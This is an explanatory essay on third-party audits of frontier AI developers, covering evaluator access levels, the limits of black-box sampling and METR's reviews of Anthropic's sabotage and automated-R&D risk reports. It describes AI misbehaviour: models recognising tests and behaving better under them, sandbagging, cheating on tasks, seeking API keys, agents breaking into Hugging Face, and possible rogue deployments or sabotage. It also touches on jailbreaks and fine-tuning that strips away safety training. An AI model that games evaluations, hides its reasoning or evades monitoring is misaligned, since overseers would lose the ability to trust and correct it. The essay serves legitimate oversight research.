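# Third-party AI audits: should they be mandatory, what may evaluators see, and what may they publish?

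## What is a third-party AI audit, and how does it differ from outside expert advice?

In a third-party AI audit, an outsider checks an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Financial auditors have done the equivalent for company accounts since the nineteenth century. AI auditing is only a few years old and centres on developers of "frontier" models, the general-purpose systems that are either the most capable or within about a year of them. The audits mostly address severe risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, theft of the models, and models that act against their developers' intentions.

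Most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more openness alone would not fix this, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. An auditor who sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion could help with both problems.

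Much of the outside scrutiny that developers invite is expert advice, not auditing. A developer that asks for advice picks the question and can ignore the answer. In an audit, the auditor reports whether the developer meets a standard that the developer cannot adjust to suit the result. Good advice may improve a model's safety more than a mediocre audit would, but it gives outsiders much less to rely on, because they usually cannot tell what the developer asked, what the expert replied or what the developer did in response.

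Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI own the models and the evidence, and they usually decide which outsiders get access. Non-profit evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and the biosecurity group SecureBio, test models and review developers' evidence. Commercial firms include Accenture, the big accountancy firms and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. Unaffiliated researchers, at universities or on their own, mostly work with products that any customer can use.

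### What developers publish

A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which reports what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, and which safeguards the developer put in place. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a financial statement, which management prepares and an outsider then verifies. However, they say that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and omit their methods, and that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors.

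In a risk report, a developer argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose, giving evidence for each step. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example, written as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. It assesses the risk that the company's deployed models will take autonomous actions, against their developer's intentions, that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

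METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the structure of that argument. Anthropic listed nine pathways to harm, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or sabotaging decisions inside a government. For each pathway, it named the mitigating factors and estimated their strength. The argument rested on three general claims about the model, Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to hold dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next. The evidence included capability tests, observations of deployed models, comparisons with earlier generations and trials on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Because the claims are separate, a critic can accept some and dispute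 others. METR agreed with the first but only "mostly" agreed with the other two.

Anthropic cut some passages from the published version because, it said, the details might help people misuse models or were commercially sensitive. The cuts covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each cut in the text, and METR, which had both versions, confirmed that the marks were accurate. Anthropic gave much the same reasons a year later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), with computing power and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Readers of a redacted report therefore have to take some steps of the argument on trust, unless someone independent has read the full text.

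### From advice to audit

Expert consultation and paid red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model's safeguards or provoke bad behaviour) are the forms of outside work closest to ordinary consultancy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, uses the term "supplementation" for cases where a developer lacks staff or specialist knowledge and brings in outsiders to design a test or help during a busy period. The Forum says this is "less about evaluating claims related to the safety of a model". Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI comes close to this description. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists Goodfire among four outside evaluators. Goodfire's task is to analyse models during training and help with debugging and alignment. Its "primary audience", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is OpenAI's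 own researchers. Goodfire will also publish findings, but it has not been asked to give a verdict on OpenAI.

In pre-release testing, outsiders run experiments on a model before the public can use it. AISI and CAISI have done this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that the developers addressed before release. An evaluator with independent methods can catch errors that the developer's own tests would repeat. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the model could behave worse than it did in any of the tests. Testing a model also reveals little about the company that developed it, such as whether anyone there reads the alerts from its monitoring systems.

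External review starts from the developer's own risk report. METR began its official review of Anthropic's pilot report on 20 August 2025, when the company shared a draft with its proposed redactions. METR also read an internal Anthropic critique, asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, sent follow-up questions and interviewed one employee to check the company's answers. It graded issues as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim, while a critical one would probably change the conclusion. The first version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

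That agreement was not guaranteed. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review which found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. This finding concerns the quality of the argument, so the risk might still be low for reasons that Anthropic failed to establish.

METR distinguishes external review from holistic assessment, in which the outsider builds the case for risk or safety. An external reviewer can spot a weak inference, but the developer has already chosen which threats to discuss and which evidence to present. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR itself chose the question, which was whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies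 gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models write before they answer, and non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It could reach such a conclusion because it examined the companies and their controls as well as the models.

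A compliance reviewer checks whether a developer keeps its own commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out how this could be done for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will keep severe risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these from adequacy reviews, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and its implementation would be enough to contain the risk. A developer can comply fully with a weak framework, so a compliance review alone does not show that the risk is contained.

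Their proposal leaves much of the review's design open. A reviewer might look only at organisation charts and published policies, or might also read internal reports, interview staff and inspect code and monitoring systems. The reviewer can assess the company against the framework as written, or first translate the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one. In a minimal review, one of the Big Four accountancy firms reads the governance documents and the company announces that a review took place. In a comprehensive one, accountants and subject experts use every kind of source once a year, and the company publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both would count as third-party compliance reviews, so readers can learn very little about a review from that label alone.

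Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve conduct, partly because research on other kinds of audits has found that employees perform better when they anticipate one and sometimes tell outsiders about problems they have kept from senior management. The drawbacks they list are staff time, fees, leaks, and false reassurance if the reviewer is wrong. As evidence on leaks, they cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of companies and gives no rate per review, so it shows that the risk is real but not how large it is for AI.

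They don't call any of this an "audit". For them, an auditor typically checks compliance with legal duties, follows a more formal procedure and offers a higher level of assurance, as in the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of certain online platforms and search engines. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more broadly. Their auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information, and uses it to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

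Anthropic's information security, for example, is externally certified under ISO 27001, an international standard that neither Anthropic nor its certifier can rewrite to suit a particular audit. Frontier model safety has no comparably mature standard, and the standards that do exist are still changing fast. Brundage and colleagues therefore write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". Yet in the same paper they count METR's 2025 review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit can support, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Under a strict definition, METR's work was a review, because it judged an argument on its merits and had no external standard to hold Anthropic to.

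### Three separate questions

Whatever an outside review is called, its value to the public depends on whether the developer may refuse it, what the evaluator may see, and what the evaluator may say afterwards. In public debate, people often blur these questions by using words such as "independent" or "mandatory", although a review can be strong on one and weak on another.

A law that makes audits mandatory doesn't settle what auditors may see or publish unless it addresses those questions too. For example, a law could require every developer to give an auditor access to everything, but send the report to a regulator that keeps it secret. The public would then learn nothing from the audit. Serious proposals also include some confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version.

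The four-company assessment of early 2026 was set up in nearly the opposite way. Participation was voluntary, and each company could leave silently at any point before it approved METR's use of its non-public information, so a reader of the report cannot rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR had a fairly strong right to publish. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report, and METR would flag a redaction if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

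An evaluator may also see information that it cannot publish. In 2025 METR read Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions but could not publish them, and a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication (Anthropic requested no changes). By contrast, a university researcher who tests a public chatbot has access to very little information, but none of it is confidential.

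### From brief tests to company access

Outside testers had little access at first. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team that later became METR tested early versions of it. The team had neither the final model nor the ability to fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks), and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require experiments with both. Access widened slowly. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They rarely had more than a few weeks for testing and often had only days.

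Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contains the main case against this approach to testing. External evaluators often received the final version of a model shortly before its public release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures and controls, which evaluators cannot assess by testing the model.

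An incident in July 2026 gave a concrete example to support the argument for looking beyond the interface, as document reviews and the four-company assessment had already done. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research argues that tests on a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident, with a total of six days on site.

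In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research laboratory Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to examine the company's alignment evaluations, while Apollo Research has four months. Mother Jones objected that none of this amounts to the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, because in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to.

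## What must an evaluator be able to see and test?

An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. This is enough to prove that the model gives dangerous answers, by producing one, but not to prove that it never will. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for giving auditors more access. At the time, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access.

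Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access from three other kinds. Grey-box access shows an evaluator some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers it acquires in training) and activations (the values it computes while processing an input), and allows the evaluator to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access means documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access, and that auditors should disclose what access they had because readers need this to interpret the results. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public and regulators false confidence. Three of the authors worked at Apollo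 Research, an evaluator that stands to gain from deeper access.

Later writers use broadly the same levels of access but disagree on where each begins. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues put it close to white-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt Charnock's levels but move the model's raw reasoning text from the lowest level to the middle one. Their Google-supported study drew on 39 experts, and they report that the field has no common framework for describing access. Reporting "grey-box access" therefore tells readers very little, and a list of what the developer provided would be more useful.

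### Black-box queries

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It points out that queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on models of any design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, but this is true only if the evaluator tests the same version that customers use and the model responds to tests as it does to other requests.

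Even when both conditions hold, a clean result supports a limited conclusion. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times on tasks typical of real use and sees no failure. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on the failure. If customers send a million similar requests a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures a day.

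Rare faults are much harder to find. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs has about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 runs (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The evaluator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the system handled a million requests a day, customers would meet the fault about 100 times a day.

These figures also assume that the runs are independent, that the evaluator notices every failure and that the test tasks resemble real ones. The last assumption is the weakest. Casper and colleagues note that there are so many possible inputs that evaluators have to choose prompts by judgement, and their choices affect the result. Attackers search for the unusual requests that make a model fail, and a bound on the average failure rate does not measure how hard that search would be. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get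 around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off).

### When the model recognises a test

The 1% bound does not hold if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model that recognises every test and behaves well only then would pass 300 runs, or 30,000, whatever its failure rate in real use. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only about 30 of the 300 runs give any information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. The evaluator cannot make this correction without knowing what share of the tests the model recognised.

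Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found low rates of deception. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested might partly explain the low rates.

A similar problem can arise even if the model does not recognise the test. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to work in secure environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the tests.

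Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help with either problem, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested. The evaluator needs tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence other than the model's answers.

### Probabilities, reasoning and versions without safeguards

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful reply to a particular prompt. If the chance is one in 10,000, estimating it by sampling would take thousands of runs. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect this access to give more accurate estimates of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. But a harmful reply can take countless forms, and the evaluator still has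 to think of the right prompt. Reading the probabilities also doesn't solve the problem of test recognition, because a model that behaves differently under test will produce different probabilities there too.

The model's written reasoning is more useful for that purpose. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, or nothing at all. With the raw text, an evaluator can distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or has stopped trying. They can also count how often the text mentions that the model is probably being tested, and compare its behaviour in those runs with the others. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence, because the text may omit things that affect the model's answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their own decisions tended not to match the reasoning behind them.

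Safeguards also hide a model's abilities. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. If the public product refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have helped. Some developers therefore provide a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, or let the evaluator switch the classifiers off. The evaluator can then estimate how much harm could result if the safeguards failed.

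The helpful-only version is of little use for judging safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that adversarial testing use a model with representative safeguards, since the evaluator wants to know whether an attacker could get past them. An evaluator without access to any other version can estimate the model's abilities but not the risk from the public product, which also depends on its safeguards.

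Developers can also share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, so that an evaluator can see when a behaviour changed. If deception fell during training just as the model's remarks about being tested became more common, the evaluator would have good reason to doubt the low final deception rate.

### Fine-tuning and white-box access

Refusal training may leave dangerous knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can use the same method to bring out abilities that refusals normally hide. If the model still cannot do the task afterwards, the evaluator has much better evidence that the ability is missing than refusals would provide. Fine-tuning also helps show what a model could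 do if customers fine-tuned it or someone stole its weights.

Both positive and negative results from fine-tuning can mislead. Developers may spend weeks or months working out the code and settings needed to fine-tune a large model, so an evaluator without their help may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. An evaluator who uses too many examples may teach the model something it did not know.

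White-box access lets evaluators search for failures more systematically. They can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or an internal value would alter the output. Software can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, where a human tester would have to guess. Evaluators can also change the model's internal values, called activations, directly. This may expose a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that triggers it. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2025 as evidence that such attacks can uncover dangerous capabilities that ordinary prompting misses.

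The advantage of white-box access is less clear for language models than for image models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. They also say that some of the most effective attacks on language models are prompts written by hand, and that others were developed on an openly available model and then found to work on a closed one. Still, automated white-box searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which human testers would be very unlikely to try.

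White-box access also lets researchers study what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare many answers and look for a pattern, but with access to the model's activations, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to users' politics.

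An evaluator could treat test recognition in much the same way. It would first look for a pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then suppress that pattern and repeat the 300 runs. If failures appeared, the original 1% bound would be no guide to real use. If none appeared, the evaluator should be somewhat more confident in the bound, though it may have suppressed the wrong pattern. Interpretability, the study of these internal workings, is still immature, and Casper and colleagues describe its methods as imperfect.

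None of this requires the developer to hand over a copy of the model. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers and cannot copy the weights. This would lower the security risk of deep access, but building interfaces that are both flexible and secure was still a research problem when they wrote.

### Documents, code and staff

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an evaluator with complete access to one model could still badly misjudge the company. An auditor might clear the flagship product but miss an internal model with broader permissions. After the audit, the company might relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool, so that the findings no longer apply. Or it might protect its public interface well but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor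 approved.

Evaluators need records to find such problems. Training data can show whether a model was trained on the test questions and which dangerous subjects the data covered. Records of real use would help evaluators write tests that look like ordinary requests. Code and system settings show which tools and filters the model runs with. Internal test results help evaluators decide where to look, and full transcripts let them check whether a poor score came from a lack of ability or a badly designed test.

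Charnock and colleagues describe three levels at which developers can share this material. At the lowest, the company only makes statements about its internal tests. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that OpenAI's own results did not contradict METR's findings. That is better than nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. At the middle level, evaluators learn the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, they receive complete reports and transcripts, which could reveal that a company had reported only the results with safeguards switched on.

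Staff interviews help evaluators check whether people follow the written rules. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) group interviews with incident records as "operational" information, separate from organisation charts, internal reports and technical logs. They are writing about auditors appointed by the company, but outsiders need the same evidence. Gomez and colleagues also expect findings about governance to stay valid for longer than findings about a model, because companies change their decision-making slowly while attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

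The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe a system as its designers intended it and may not reflect how it works under stress. METR's reviews of unredacted risk reports rely heavily on documents. A reviewer who only reads can find a gap in an argument but is much less likely to discover a new way around a safeguard, so evaluators need to be able to test at least some of the claims they read.

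### Time

Evaluators need enough time to use the access they are given. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a week or less before the model's release in 2025. Apollo could not fully interpret the model's low deception rates, and a week leaves little time to design tests that a model won't recognise as tests.

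Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses. They tend to lack the time to build new tests, repeat failed ones or write the supporting software that an AI agent needs for complex tasks. As a result, a dangerous model can look safe, and a safe one can look dangerous because evaluators have no chance to check a surprising result.

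In the sampling example, if each run takes an hour, an evaluator would need to run 250 copies of the model at once, day and night, to complete 30,000 runs in five days. Over four weeks, about 45 copies would be enough. A developer that limits how fast evaluators may send requests therefore also limits what they can conclude.

Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model so much during the evaluation that the findings no longer apply to the final version. An evaluator could reduce this last problem by starting on an early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

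### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a high level does not imply a favourable verdict. In the table, a "safety case" is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to develop or release.

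| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor verifies | What the auditor must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with reasoning text, output scores and the option to switch off classifiers; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Whether dangerous capabilities appear in standard tests; whether safeguards have basic failures; whether documents plainly contradict stated policies | Most company statements, including those about training; that staff follow the documents; that no undisclosed systems exist |
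| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; safety cases; interviews across departments | Months at least | Whether a sample of the company's tests gives the reported results; whether the company followed its release rules; whether the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are representative; that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
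| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | All important parts of the safety case; major training runs and releases as they happen | That the monitoring works; that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving auditors, for example with small hidden training runs | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

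The 300-run test belongs at AAL-1. As an example of a conclusion at that level, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. This wording is suitably modest because it reports what the auditor found in a given time and does not claim that the model lacks the ability. They put the search for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests, at AAL-2 because it requires access to the model's internals.

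They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Until then, even a thorough audit will depend on some trust in the company.

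### The developers' case for narrower access

The Frontier Model Forum argues that access should depend on the assessment's purpose. Its August 2025 report says evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and names training data and model weights as assets to protect. This would rule out deep access as a default, though not for every assessment.

The argument is sound for many tasks. To judge whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge, an evaluator needs the questions, the scoring rules and expertise in biology, but not the model's weights. An evaluator who repeats a developer's test needs a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring method. They may uncover errors in the original work or find that small changes in wording alter the result. The Forum adds that developers cannot always support a full repeat,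 because some tests depend on techniques or infrastructure they cannot safely share.

Someone must decide what access an evaluator needs before the evaluator knows what there is to find. A developer can keep that access narrow by choosing a narrow question. For example, it might ask whether the public version of its model refuses a list of dangerous requests. Black-box access is enough to answer that, and the answer may be reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone who got past the refusals.

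Advocates of deeper access also want it to be proportionate. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models, and white-box access with comprehensive information for large jumps in capability or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. The main disagreement is over who decides what an audit examines and who settles disputes about access. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope when problems emerge, send disputes to an independent mediator, and have auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason.

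## What do unredacted reports show that the public versions do not?

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to text and data that the public cannot see. METR said the redacted passages made little difference to its conclusions in the first two reviews, and that Anthropic's answers to its questions made somewhat more. Two later reviews examined what Anthropic wrote about automated research. In one, METR found the evidence too weak to support Anthropic's conclusion. For the other, METR read a private version of the report that was less reassuring than the public one.

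### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

Anthropic sent METR the full and redacted versions of its pilot report, sample data from its tests of Claude Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind its decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems, what had happened with a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

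Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing content bore on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

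Materiality is the most useful of these to a reader, because one missing number can matter more to an argument than a long redacted passage. As worded, though, the criterion covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement, so it could miss a passage that was the main reason METR agreed with a claim. In practice, METR read the criterion more broadly and named the redactions that mattered to its assessment of any claim.

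Those redactions all concerned how Opus 4 compared with other models. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model whose limits the company already knew. To support this, the full report estimated the increase in "effective compute", the computation a developer would need to reach the same performance if its algorithms had not improved. It also described how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1, which Anthropic wanted the same conclusion to cover.

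METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these details secret but recommended a public summary of them. In the final report, Anthropic said it had shared the information with METR. The hidden material supported Anthropic's conclusion. METR says it accepted the extension to Opus 4.1 on the basis of redacted information, so the public has to take METR's word for that step.

Any expert could have raised METR's main disagreement with the pilot report after reading only the public version. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason in writing to act on a bad goal, because simple decisions of this kind could be "instinctual". This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence in the report's overall conclusion.

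### The Opus 4.6 report, February and March 2026

In the pilot, Anthropic relied on the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks. By early 2026 it had a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and relied more on evidence that the model had no dangerous goals and could not have hidden such goals from the company's tests. This argument is harder for an outsider to check because it depends on how good the tests are.

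For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR received a draft of the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic produced a revised report on 3 March, which led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

The public version had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to the protection of intellectual property and one to public safety. METR mostly accepted these labels, but said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive without containing intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. Overall, the redacted information "did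 not have a large influence" on METR's conclusions.

The private correspondence had more effect. METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points, and it notes several places in its review where an answer changed its view.

| Subject | What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power | Further results from an automated scan of the tasks; the scan had failed on 4% of them, and staff had done a basic check of those | Downgraded a significant issue to minor |
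| Why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research | Some information about the cause | Dropped a minor issue |
| Whether the model writes down its reasoning when it decides to cheat | It generally did so in a test with impossible tasks | Dropped a minor issue |
| A test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that nobody notices | Its performance was low | Dropped a minor issue |
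| A test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed | The experiments had methodological problems, and the true score was probably lower than the published one | Slightly less worried about the model, slightly more worried about errors in other experiments |
| How Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes in scale and training | Concluded that good behaviour by Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6 |
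| The model's tendency to acquire API keys, which are credentials for online services | More details, and that the tendency had no clear source | Listed it as an example of clearly misaligned behaviour |

Most of these answers favoured Anthropic, but some did not. The correction about the unnoticed side task, for example, was reassuring about the model, because the public score had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability at covert work. But it also revealed that Anthropic had published a flawed result in a report whose conclusion depended on many such results.

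METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of the four claims behind that conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also thought Anthropic had given very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

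Both objections came mostly from public documents and METR's own experiments. When METR measured how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not tested the two models in exactly the same way. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

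### Automated research, February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that a model could automate research and development, including AI research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this section, but it relied heavily there on internal tests, monitoring data and a staff survey that it had only summarised. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to measure how much a developer has withheld, because it misses evidence that was never included in the report.

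Anthropic provided a private supplement for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It contained an internal critique of the risk report, some results from monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, the survey questions, and information about how Anthropic had followed up with respondents.

The survey was Anthropic's main evidence. The company had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

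METR found several problems when it read the questionnaire. The lowest likelihood staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw a 1% chance, so even 16 people all choosing it could not establish that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and opening lines that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

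Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had counted this person as a "no" because it thought they were "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people gave the model a chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR rated this a significant issue, but removed it from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One answer out of 16 is not enough to determine how dangerous a model is, but nobody outside the company could have found the error from the public text.

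METR's broader criticism did not depend on private information. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that a model could do the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, and that this alone might speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

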